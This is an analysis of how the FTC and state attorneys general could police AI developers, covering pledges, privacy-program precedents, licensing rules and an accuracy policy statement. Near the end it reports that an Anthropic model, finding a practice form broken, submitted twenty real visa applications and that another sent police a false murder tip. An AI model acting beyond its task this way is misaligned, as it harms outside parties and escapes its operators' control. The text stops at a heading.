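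Consumers are more likely to care about and remember a company's claim that its AI is safe than its promise to set up a board committee, but it is much easier for the FTC to prove that a company failed to set up the committee. A company will also rarely fall short if it decides what its own controls have to achieve. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

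### Sixty cases about privacy promises

The FTC has more experience enforcing voluntary promises in privacy than in AI. European law restricts sending personal data to countries that protect it less well. US companies have been able to receive such data by joining one of three successive programs: Safe Harbor (2000 to 2015), Privacy Shield (2016 to 2020) and the Data Privacy Framework (since 2023). The European Union's highest court struck down the first two, mainly over US government surveillance.

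All three programs rely on self-certification. Each year, a company tells the Commerce Department that it follows a set of privacy principles, and it says the same in its privacy policy. Commerce publishes a list of members. Joining is voluntary, but a company that falsely claims to be a member or to follow the principles is deceiving consumers under Section 5, and the FTC can sue.

The FTC brought 39 cases under Safe Harbor and more than 20 under Privacy Shield. Most were against companies that claimed to be members but had let their certification lapse or had never finished applying. In June 2014, the agency finalized settlements with fourteen companies, including the owners of three professional football teams. The FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica also involved a lapsed Privacy Shield certification.

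The FTC accused actual members of breaking the principles much less often. The first such case was against Google, which in 2011 settled allegations that it had used Gmail users' information to launch Buzz, a social network, without giving them proper notice or choice. Facebook faced a similar claim later that year, and Myspace in 2012.

This imbalance exists because FTC staff can compare a privacy policy with a public list in a few minutes, but need a full investigation to learn what a company does with its data. The agency did not bring even an easy case under Safe Harbor until 2009, nine years after the program began. Under the Joint Commitment, it would probably catch a developer with no auditor long before it caught one whose auditor had done a poor job.

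The Joint Commitment has no equivalent of Commerce's list. If the department published each developer's auditor and the date of its latest audit, the FTC could check for false claims at very little cost, and the public would have a basic register of participating companies. But members of the privacy programs get a legal way to receive European data in return for joining. A developer that signs the Joint Commitment gets some goodwill from the White House, and could decide that this isn't worth the legal risk.

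The remedies were also modest. FTC orders in these cases generally forbade the company to misrepresent its membership, so it could comply by removing the claim from its website. Some later orders also required a former member to either keep protecting the data it had collected under the program or delete it. An AI order could similarly require a developer that gave up its audits to keep auditing the models it had already released under the pledge.

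The FTC can seek a large penalty only if the company is already under an order. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 over false privacy assurances to users of Apple's Safari browser, and part of the case concerned its claim to follow an advertising industry code. The FTC could seek that penalty because Google had violated the Buzz order.

### Eight states sue over safety claims

State attorneys general enforce consumer protection laws that are nearly identical to Section 5, and many of those laws allow penalties for a first violation. The President cannot fire them, which matters much more since *Trump v. Slaughter*. A state could sue over a broken White House pledge even if the FTC chose not to.

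Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, four months after Florida did. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that the chatbot fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI responds that its age-group protections lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on rules for all developers.

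These suits are a better test of safety claims than any case the FTC has brought so far. The states should easily show that the claims matter, because parents deciding whether to let a 13-year-old use a chatbot care a great deal about safety. The states must also show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people about the risk, but a deception claim doesn't require proof that ChatGPT caused a particular death. OpenAI will probably argue that "safe" is too general to be true or false, or that it disclosed the chatbot's limits.

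If a judge rules that a general safety claim is a statement of fact, the FTC and the states could use the ruling against developers that exaggerate how robust their controls are. But courts in different states might disagree, and a settlement would leave the question open, as most of the FTC's privacy settlements did. The states are also suing over how ChatGPT treats its users. Even a complete victory would not establish that consumers care whether a developer audits the models it uses only internally.

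### Does enforcement reward silence?

A developer might promise four weeks of outside testing for every model, fall behind a competitor, and cut one test to two weeks without telling anyone. A second developer might promise nothing and test for three days. The FTC could sue the first for deception but not the second, even though the second took the bigger risk. The first developer's lawyers will therefore advise it to promise less in the future.

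Companies already hedge their safety promises. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* concedes that the 2023 pledges used words such as "developing" and "prioritizing". In the December 2026 timetable, the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. Other promises are too general to break. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others accepted in December 2026. They include "a human-centred approach" to AI, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that a company had not taken one.

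A developer that makes no safety promises may lose large customers, such as hospitals and banks, to one that lets outsiders check its work. Most people who use a chatbot don't ask about such checks, and it is too early to tell whether Microsoft or Amazon will lose any business by staying out of the Joint Commitment.

Some states now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so these companies can no longer stay completely silent about safety. The FTC can also use its unfairness authority against a company that has promised nothing, but it would then have to prove actual or likely injury.

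In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford gives a different reason to want companies to keep making promises. He argues that legislators need evidence that a practice works before they require it, and that voluntary commitments can supply it. If he is right, suing over every missed target could discourage the experiments that a later law would draw on. The FTC could avoid most of this problem by taking action against companies that lie about what they have done and being lenient with those that admit they are late.

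Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, dismissed the pledge, telling ABC News that self-regulation by big technology companies has been "a proven failure". She pointed to the social media companies that asked to police themselves a decade ago. She wants Congress to legislate for AI as it did for railroads, medicines and nuclear power. She also said people should take the FTC's investigation of AI companies "with a huge grain of salt", because Ferguson has said the President decides what the agency does.

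Khan's doubt about the FTC is a stronger objection to this approach than her history of social media. A broken promise matters legally only if somebody sues over it, and a White House that presents the accord as a success has little reason to let the FTC announce that a signatory ignored it. But the FTC confirmed the day after the signing that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and it sent both companies document demands in October, so the pledge did not protect them much.

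The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favorable to the pledge. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. But in the Institute's *Cato’s Londoño: Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won’t Reassure Anyone*, he criticizes a separate, voluntary White House plan for testing models because its purpose is unclear. An unpublished framework would also be a problem for the FTC, which could hardly show that consumers were misled about a standard they had never been able to read.

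### What the audits could tell the government

Under the Joint Commitment, the auditors report to a committee of the audited company's own board. The companies did not promise to publish the reports or send them to the government, so the audits alone do not provide a way to track AI development.

An audit produces an outsider's assessment of a developer's controls, written before anyone knew there would be a lawsuit. The FTC can demand that assessment from the developer and send a demand to the auditor as well. Without an audit, the agency has to piece together the state of the controls from emails and logs. It could also use a 6(b) order to make all six signatories report their auditors' findings every year. Orders to fewer than ten companies normally don't need White House approval, but these six may make up so much of the frontier industry that the FTC would need it anyway.

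A developer might try to keep an audit secret by having its lawyers commission it. Capital One did this with a consultant's report on its 2019 data breach. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the consultant would have written much the same report without a lawsuit. A company that has publicly promised regular audits would have even more trouble claiming that it ordered one just for its lawyers.

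The audit reports could still leave out most of what anyone tracking AI development needs. An auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which could involve anything from weeks of attacking the model to an afternoon reading the company's procedures. The auditor doesn't have to record how much computing power the developer used, who holds the weights or what the developer plans to train next. An audit might reveal an unreleased model, since the pledge covers controls during training, but the audit has no deadline, so the report could come after the model's release.

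The developer pays the auditors, who may also write more cautiously if they expect the FTC to read their reports. PricewaterhouseCoopers' favorable report on Facebook's privacy controls shows how little an outside assessment can be worth. The FTC should therefore ask for the auditor's contract and working notes along with the report, to learn what the auditor asked to see and what the developer refused to show.

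## Could the FTC write a licensing rule?

To license AI development without new legislation, the FTC would need a trade regulation rule. Such a rule would cover every developer that met its definition, including start-ups the FTC had never heard of, and the agency could seek civil penalties for a first knowing violation. The Joint Commitment, by contrast, covers only the six companies that signed it, and a consent order covers only the company that agreed to it.

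Imagine that the Commission wanted to adopt the following:

> It is an unfair practice to train an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations without written approval from the Federal Trade Commission.

Congress set the procedure for such rules in 1975, in Section 18 of the FTC Act, and later made it stricter. It is much longer than the procedure most federal agencies follow.

### The steps of Section 18

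1. *Advance notice.* The Commission publishes a description of the problem, its objectives and the alternatives it is considering, and asks for comments. It also sends the notice to the committees that oversee it in the House and Senate.
2. *Prevalence.* The Commission can propose a rule only if it has reason to believe that the unfair or deceptive practice is prevalent. As Jung (2026) explains in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, it can point to its own past cease and desist orders or to information that "indicates a widespread pattern".
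3. *Proposed rule and economic analysis.* The Commission publishes the text for comment. If the rule would affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, it must also publish a preliminary analysis of the benefits, costs and alternatives.
4. *Hearing.* Interested people can ask to speak at an informal hearing. If they dispute a fact that matters to the rule, they may get to cross-examine witnesses, which is rare in federal rulemaking.
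5. *Final rule.* The Commission votes on the final text and explains why the practice is prevalent and unfair, and what the rule will do to the economy.
6. *Court review.* Opponents have 60 days to challenge the rule, either in the D.C. Circuit or in the circuit where they are based. The court must set the rule aside if substantial evidence does not support it.

The licensing rule would run into trouble at the second step, where the statute requires an *unfair* practice to be prevalent. Every frontier developer trains without FTC approval, because there is no approval to get, but the FTC would still have to show that large training runs generally cause substantial injury to consumers or are likely to. It would have the same problem in a lawsuit over a single training run, and it does not appear to have any past orders about dangerous capabilities to cite.

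The economic analysis would certainly apply. Suppose a developer has tied up $1 billion in chips and other preparations for a training run, the money costs it 10% a year, and the FTC takes three months to decide:

$1 billion × 10% × 3/12 = $25 million

Four such delays a year would reach the $100 million threshold. The benefits would be much harder to estimate, since they depend on how likely an unlicensed model is to cause a disaster. This may not matter much in court, because the FTC Act generally stops judges from reviewing the quality of the analysis, though they can throw out a rule if the agency failed to prepare an analysis.

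At the hearing, developers could ask to cross-examine the FTC's experts on those probabilities, so the agency would need witnesses willing to defend specific estimates in public.

### How long it would take

Jeffrey Lubbers, a law professor, calculated in 2015 that the FTC's rules under this procedure had taken an average of 5.57 years. The agency has been faster since it simplified its hearings in 2021, at least on subjects that few people dispute:

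| Rule | Advance notice | Proposed rule | Hearing began | Final rule published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating governments and businesses | December 2021 | October 2022 | May 2023 | March 2024 | 26 months |
| Fake reviews and testimonials | November 2022 | July 2023 | February 2024 | August 2024 | 21 months |
| Subscription cancellation | October 2019 | April 2023 | January 2024 | November 2024 | 61 months |

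The rule against impersonating government agencies met little opposition, but a licensing rule would be opposed by some of the richest companies in the world. Three to five years from advance notice to final rule seems realistic, followed by at least another year in court. If the Commission began in January 2027, developers might need their first licenses between 2031 and 2033. A new President takes office in January 2029 and could have the commissioners drop the rule.

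By then, developers would have trained several more generations of models. The FTC would normally have to repeat most of the Section 18 procedure to change the threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule could include a formula that raised the threshold automatically, but the FTC would have to predict years in advance how fast training methods would improve.

### Three rules that failed or stalled

#### Children's advertising, 1978

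In 1978 the FTC proposed to ban all television ads aimed at children too young to understand that ads are trying to sell them something. It also wanted to ban ads aimed at somewhat older children for the most sugary foods. As Fentonmiller recalls, a Washington Post editorial mocked the FTC as a "great national nanny". Advertisers persuaded a federal judge to remove the FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, from the proceeding because of his public remarks, and the FTC took about a year to get the ruling reversed.

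Congress hindered the FTC more than the courts did. In 1980 it let the agency's funding lapse, which briefly shut the agency down. It then passed a law that barred the FTC from using unfairness as a ground for restricting children's advertising. The FTC gave up on its proposed children's advertising rule in 1981, and the legal bar is still in the U.S. Code.

The 1980 law also added the advance notice and the economic analysis to the FTC's rulemaking procedure, so the backlash against one rule made every later rule harder to issue. An AI licensing rule could provoke a similar reaction. Congress might bar the FTC from using its unfairness power against AI developers at all, which would also end the lawsuits and settlements the agency can pursue now.

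#### Commercial surveillance, 2022

In August 2022 the Commission voted 3–2 to publish an advance notice on "commercial surveillance", meaning the collection and use of people's data for profit. Its 95 questions covered data security, targeted advertising, children, discrimination by automated systems and many other topics, and one was about how prevalent algorithmic error is. The FTC received more than 11,000 comments.

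The Commission had still not proposed a rule when Lina Khan left as chair in January 2025, and apparently has not since. The subject was probably too broad for Section 18. The Commission would have had to show that each practice it wanted to regulate was both unfair and prevalent, then defend those findings at a hearing. "Frontier AI training" is a narrower subject, but a licensing rule would have to address cybersecurity, biological weapons, runaway agents and model theft, and each would need its own evidence.

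People outside the agency can also ask it for a rule. PolicyRisk (2026) lists a petition for a rule that would make companies disclose their use of AI to profile customers and manipulate prices. The FTC took comments on the petition until February 2026. In August the agency proposed a policy on much the same subject. Companies that secretly vary prices from customer to customer could face charges under the policy, according to ABC News' *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (2026). The current Commission seems to prefer policy statements to rules.

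#### Subscription cancellation, 2024

The "click to cancel" rule required sellers to make a subscription as easy to cancel as it was to start. When the FTC proposed it in 2023, it estimated that the effect on the economy would be under $100 million a year and therefore published no preliminary analysis. The judge who ran the hearing disagreed. The agency had estimated that 106,000 businesses sold such subscriptions, so the cost would pass $100 million unless each business needed fewer than 23 hours of professional help at the lowest rates. The Commission accepted that the effect would pass $100 million but published only a final analysis, with the final rule.

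On July 8, 2025, six days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Eighth Circuit struck it down in *Custom Communications v. FTC*. The FTC had skipped a step that the statute requires, and the judges held that businesses had therefore lost their chance to challenge the agency's cost estimates and suggest cheaper alternatives while the Commission could still change the rule. The judges made clear that they were not endorsing the practices the rule was meant to stop. Bode, in *click to cancel*, instead blames a court "stocked with Trump appointees", and the panel did include two. In January 2025, another appeals court had thrown out an FTC rule on car dealers because the agency had skipped the advance notice.

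The FTC has restarted its work on a subscription cancellation rule. It published a petition for a new rule in December 2025 and was preparing another advance notice early in 2026. Bode reports that New York City has meanwhile adopted its own version. The FTC has achieved far more by enforcing a specific statute, the law on online subscriptions that Congress passed in 2010, than through five years of work on the rule. Using that law, it got $2.5 billion from Amazon in September 2025 over its Prime subscriptions.

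### Does Section 18 allow licenses?

Even if the FTC followed the correct procedure, it would still need the power to issue licenses. Section 18 lets the agency "define with specificity" which practices are unfair or deceptive, and add requirements that prevent them. The FTC's lawyers would argue that approval before training a model is such a requirement, because it prevents injuries that dangerous models would cause.

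A federal appeals court rejected similar reasoning in *Katharine Gibbs School v. FTC* (1979). The FTC had written a rule requiring vocational schools to, among other things, give partial refunds to students who dropped out. The court set the rule aside because the FTC had treated violations of its requirements as the unfair practice, without properly defining the unfair practice they were meant to prevent. The licensing rule has the same flaw, because it would treat training without approval as the unfair practice even when the model is harmless and nobody is hurt.

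The FTC approves some things in advance, but only where Congress has told it to. For example, a 2020 law requires a private authority that regulates horse racing to get the FTC's approval for its rules on doping and track safety. No law gives the agency a similar job for AI models.

The Commission might try to avoid the problem by requiring developers to get approval from a private certifier instead. However, the 1980 law also barred the FTC from using Section 18 to regulate "standards and certification activities", after the agency had proposed a rule on the organizations that write product standards. The FTC could perhaps still require developers to get a certificate, but it would have trouble writing rules for the certifiers, and a certificate is worth little if nobody checks the companies that issue it.

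A more modest rule would have a better chance. The FTC could declare it unfair to sell access to an agent that can spend a customer's money without first testing whether the agent stays within the customer's limits. Such a rule would define a practice, identify the injured consumers and require a step that prevents the injury. Courts have upheld rules like this, such as a 1984 rule that stopped lenders from taking a claim on a borrower's household goods. But the developer would decide whether its agent had passed the test, so the rule would be a safety standard rather than a license.

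### Major questions and the end of deference

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance needs clear permission from Congress. The doctrine can constrain administrations of either party. The Supreme Court used it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal under a vague provision of an old law. In February 2026 the Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency powers law, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

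An FTC license for frontier AI would be a clear candidate for the major questions doctrine. The agency would be claiming control over one of the largest investments in the economy, under words that Congress wrote with false advertising in mind, while Congress was debating AI bills. The FTC could reply that Congress made Section 5 broad so that the agency could deal with new practices. That is true, and it helped the FTC win the Wyndham data security case in 2015, but under the doctrine, broad language is not enough.

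Until June 2024, the FTC could also have relied on *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), which required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, even if the judges preferred another. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a law means. For example, they would at most give respectful consideration to the Commission's view that an injury can be "likely" even when its probability is low.

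The FTC would have some defenses. In *Loper Bright* the Court accepted that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, and Section 18 expressly tells the FTC to define unfair practices. Judges must still accept the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. But neither point would help much with the main objection, because whether the FTC can issue licenses is a question of law. Opponents could also choose a friendly court. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has its headquarters in Texas and could challenge the rule in the Fifth Circuit, which threw out the rule on car dealers.

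In August 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down the FTC's ban on noncompete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a competitor. She found that the agency had no power to make binding rules about unfair competition. The case is not a direct precedent for a licensing rule, because Section 18 clearly allows rules about unfair *practices*. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025, and Ferguson promised at the time to "leave the legislating" to Congress and the states (quoted in ACLU 2026).

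### Would a license restrict speech?

A licensing rule would raise a First Amendment issue if a court decided that training a model is a form of expression. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, argues that it is, because developers choose the training material, shape how the model processes it and set policies for its answers. ICLE compares this with search engines, whose results several federal district courts have treated as protected speech. On that view, a license to train would be a prior restraint, meaning the government stops speech before anyone has heard it. The Supreme Court has allowed such schemes only under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Court required a quick decision and put the burden of going to court on the censor.

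The ACLU's middle position seems more convincing. It accepts that some design choices are editorial, such as whether a chatbot will write erotica, but points out that people also use models to launch cyberattacks, drive cars and sort job applications. A license that depended on how much computing power a developer used and how well it guarded the model's weights would have little to do with the content of the model's output. But if the FTC refused a license because a model produced dangerous text, such as instructions for modifying a virus, it would be judging content and would need a very strong reason. Preventing mass deaths might be strong enough, but the FTC would have to prove the danger case by case.

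### The FTC's staff and skills

The FTC asked Congress for $383.6 million for the 2026 fiscal year and planned for about 1,100 staff, down from about 1,300 at the start of 2025. Those staff police mergers and enforce consumer protection law across most of the economy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses fewer than a hundred operating reactors and other users of nuclear material, has had about 2,800 staff and a budget of more than $900 million. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but does not license them, may be a better comparison. It has reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

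A rough estimate suggests that an AI licensing office could be fairly small. Suppose nine developers each apply for three licenses a year, and each application needs ten evaluators for eight weeks:

9 × 3 × 10 × 8 = 2,160 person-weeks

If each evaluator works 45 weeks a year, the FTC would need 48 of them, about 4% of its planned workforce. It would also need lawyers, security inspectors and specialists in biology and hacking, but Congress could pay for even two or three times as many people if it wanted to.

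Hiring them would be much harder. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, far below what a frontier developer pays an experienced researcher. The FTC set up an Office of Technology in 2023 to build this expertise, but the law firm BCLP, in *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026), refers to public reports of an "exodus" of its staff. The FTC could ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing group, to do the technical work. The confidentiality rules that limit sharing in an FTC study would matter less here, because a developer that wanted a license could agree to let the Center see its application. The FTC would then mostly handle the paperwork, which could be a reason for Congress to give the whole job to another body.

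### The easier route: the AI accuracy statement

A policy statement avoids nearly all of these requirements. The Commission can adopt one by a simple vote, without proving that a practice is prevalent or holding a hearing. Its most recent attempt to steer the AI industry this way is the proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026).

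On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aimed to replace a "patchwork" of state AI laws with one light national framework. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. It also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

The order named only one such law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado repealed and replaced it in May 2026, and the new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The FTC missed its March deadline by almost four months and published a nine-page draft on July 1, after a 2–0 vote. The think tank TechFreedom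 (2026) had urged the FTC in March to take public comments first. The FTC did so, and BCLP notes that it had not sought comments on drafts of its earlier policy statements.

#### The argument

The FTC's reasoning, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes it, goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer to what the user asked.
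2. Reasonable customers believe this.
3. A company that secretly trains its system to pursue some other aim therefore misleads them.
4. A company cannot excuse the deception by saying that a state law made it change the answers.
5. If a state law really does force a company to deceive its customers, the law conflicts with Section 5 and has to give way.

An employer might use an AI tool to rank job applicants by experience. To avoid liability under Colorado's law, the tool's developer might adjust it to recommend men and women at more similar rates. On the FTC's theory, the developer may be deceiving the employer unless it discloses the adjustment, and a line buried in the terms of service would probably not be enough. Ordinary mistakes, often called hallucinations, do not count as deception under the proposal unless the company misrepresents how often they happen.

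The first three steps are reasonable when a company has made such a claim. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) points out that these steps apply to a company's claims about its model, not to the model's output, so a company may build a chatbot with any politics it likes if it is open about them. But the FTC wants to treat nearly all AI marketing as implying that claim. Moriarty, who once advised Lina Khan, notes that in *International Harvester* the Commission rejected a similar argument from its staff, that merely selling a tractor implied it was safe.

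The last step is the weakest, because a developer that tells the employer about its adjustment can obey both Colorado and the FTC, so the two laws do not conflict. The Commission could argue instead that Colorado's law obstructs Section 5's purpose, even if a company can obey both. Moriarty finds signs of this argument in the draft and recalls that Ferguson, as Virginia's solicitor general, called the doctrine behind it "incoherent".

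#### The comments

In a letter, the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general asked the FTC to drop the statement. They argued that AI outputs are never neutral, because developers shape them at every stage, and that correcting a biased tool can make it more accurate. The ACLU gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that once favored men because they applied for jobs more aggressively, which was unrelated to their qualifications.

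Several civil liberties groups objected on free speech grounds. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) filed a joint comment. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, EFF's Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The privacy group EPIC (2026) said that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive. Fentonmiller adds that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because that would have meant judging the news itself.

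Free-market groups were more sympathetic to the goal but not to the method. The R Street Institute, in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), and ICLE both want national AI rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. R Street cited a legislative tracking service's count of more than 1,800 AI bills pending nationwide, most of them in the states. But it warned the FTC against "algorithmic speech policing", and ICLE asked for a substantial rewrite. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by TechFreedom, agreed that AI companies are not exempt from Section 5 but argued that marketing slogans are mostly boasting that no one takes literally.

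ICLE also collected warnings that AI companies give their users, such as OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%". These warnings only partly answer the FTC, because a customer who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes may still expect its developer to be trying to avoid them.

The proposal could also affect safety measures, which matters more for frontier AI than the argument about ideology. A developer that trains its model to refuse questions about pathogens is steering it away from what the user asked for. The attorneys general include refusals to help with weapons of mass destruction among the adjustments that companies rightly make. The FTC says in the draft that reasonable consumers do not expect content that the First Amendment clearly leaves unprotected, but a lot of dangerous biology appears in published papers and is probably protected. The legal risk is small because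 developers usually announce these refusals. It would be larger for a developer that secretly made its model worse at a dangerous subject, which can be harder than a refusal for a malicious user to notice and get around.

### What the statement can and cannot do

Holland & Knight (2026) still described the statement as a proposal on August 19, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Adoption would change less than the reaction suggests:

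| | Trade regulation rule | Policy statement |
|---|---|---|
| Time to adopt | About two to five years in recent cases | Usually months |
| Effect on a developer | A legal duty, with penalties for a knowing violation | No new duty, and the FTC must still prove that the developer broke Section 5 |
| Effect on a judge | Must apply the rule if it is valid | May find the reasoning persuasive or ignore it |
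| Effect on state law | Overrides state law that conflicts with it | None of its own |
| How a later Commission removes it | The Section 18 procedure again | A vote |

A policy statement can still influence companies, because lawyers read it as a list of what the FTC might sue over next, and cautious clients change their disclosures. The effect lasts only as long as the Commission keeps the policy. In September 2026, for example, the FTC withdrew a Biden-era policy that told health apps to warn users about data breaches, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*.

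The attorneys general are right that the FTC cannot override a state law by announcing that it conflicts with Section 5. Only Congress or a court can settle that. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's declaration, in the introduction to a rule, that its approval of drug labels overrode state lawsuits. Jung concludes that the FTC would need a Section 18 rule, which "could easily take multiple years". Even a rule might not be enough. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit struck down an FTC rule that declared certain state restrictions on opticians and optometrists unfair, because Congress had not clearly given the agency power over states acting as lawmakers.

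The accuracy statement would be even less useful against state laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Those laws require disclosure, which the FTC itself uses to remedy deception, and they do not require developers to change any of their models' answers.

A Commission worried about dangerous models could use the same method. It could announce that it considers releasing an agent without testing it for hacking likely to be unfair, and list the tests it expects. Developers might start running those tests as a precaution, and the FTC could publish the list years before it could finish a rule. But a developer that disagreed could release its agent anyway and wait to be sued, and the FTC would then have to prove injury, as in any other unfairness case. The current Commission is unlikely to try this. Holland & Knight describes a "dual approach" in which the agency sues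 over false claims about AI products but has cut back on cases about what the products can do.

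## The incident-reporting demand and disclosure bill of autumn 2026

A policy statement cannot make a developer tell the government that its model has misbehaved. In October 2026 a White House task force tried to impose that duty through a press statement. The FTC's chairman was one of the task force's four leaders.

### Twenty visa applications

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, five days after six AI companies signed the Joint Commitment. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, are vice chairs (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

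Its first case came within a week. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed one visa application in May and nineteen in August, but the State Department processed none of them. An Anthropic model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

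Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September, told the State Department on October 8 and told the task force on October 9. The task force responded the same day with a statement telling all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm, and work with the owners of the affected systems to prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the officials wrote. The statement, reproduced in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), did not define an incident or name a penalty.

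Even a strict reporting duty can do little about slow detection, because a company cannot report an incident it has not found. The May application went unnoticed for about four months. Anthropic told the State Department at least eight days after it found the incidents.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force also asked the President's science advisers to study the risks in cybersecurity, in biology and in "model control and accountability". Michael took on building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). The officials discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts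 work with a 120-day clock*.

The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to AI incidents. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may also let the industry set up its own regulatory body. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a body of this kind for stockbrokers. That body has power because Congress requires most brokers to join it, but no law requires AI developers to join a similar body.

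### What could make the demand binding

Stan notes that the task force has no statutory authority. A President can give orders to federal agencies but generally needs a statute to impose duties on private companies. The Joint Commitment does not help much, because its four steps do not include reporting incidents to the government, and many AI companies never signed it. An agency with a suitable statute would have to provide the legal force, and the FTC has three powers that might work.

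The best of them is the 6(b) order. The Commission could order each large developer to file a special report on any incident over the next year within 72 hours of discovering it. The FTC's past recurring reports are no precedent for this, but the statute lets the agency set any reasonable deadline, so it would have a decent argument for such an order.

The daily fines would be nearly useless against a company that hid an incident, because the FTC can't send a notice of default for a report it doesn't know is missing. The agency could fix this by also requiring a quarterly sworn statement that lists all incidents or confirms there were none. A company that hid an incident would then risk prosecution for lying.

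A civil investigative demand would get details of past incidents, which the FTC's October subpoenas reportedly seek, but it creates no duty to report future ones.

The third possibility is an unfairness case over the failure to disclose. In 2024 the FTC accused Blackbaud, which sells fundraising software to charities and schools, of unfairly giving its customers an inaccurate account of a data breach. The company had waited nearly two months to notify them and then wrongly told them that the hacker had not reached personal information, so people had no reason to protect themselves. The same theory would work against a developer that hid an agent's theft of bank details, but not for the visa applications, because the State Department is not a consumer and nobody appears to have lost anything. The theory also concerns notice to victims, while the task force wants notice to the government as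 well.

A company that ignored the October statement would therefore not violate any FTC order or rule, but it would take a political risk, since officials could open an investigation or steer government contracts elsewhere. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the threat as "potential unspecified consequences". That may be enough to persuade a company with large federal contracts to comply, but it is less likely to persuade a start-up with none.

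The task force may already have softened its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that at a mid-November meeting, officials advised federal agencies to limit, for at least twelve months, the liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Ferguson reportedly attended. The account relies on one unnamed official and comes from a software company's news page, so it needs confirmation.

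Aviation has used a bargain like this since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), provided it did not involve a crime or an accident. The reports go to NASA, which removes the names, because pilots would be reluctant to confess to the agency that can suspend their licenses. The AI task force has no such separation, because the vice chair of the group receiving breach reports also runs the FTC, which is investigating AI companies over breaches. Unless the FTC promises not to use the reports in its cases, developers' lawyers will probably advise them to disclose as little as possible.

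The FTC would have more trouble sharing information with other agencies than getting it from them. It can generally share confidential answers only for law enforcement, so Ferguson probably could not give subpoenaed logs to Kupor's personnel office, or to Michael for general planning at the Pentagon.

### A disclosure law for the FTC to enforce

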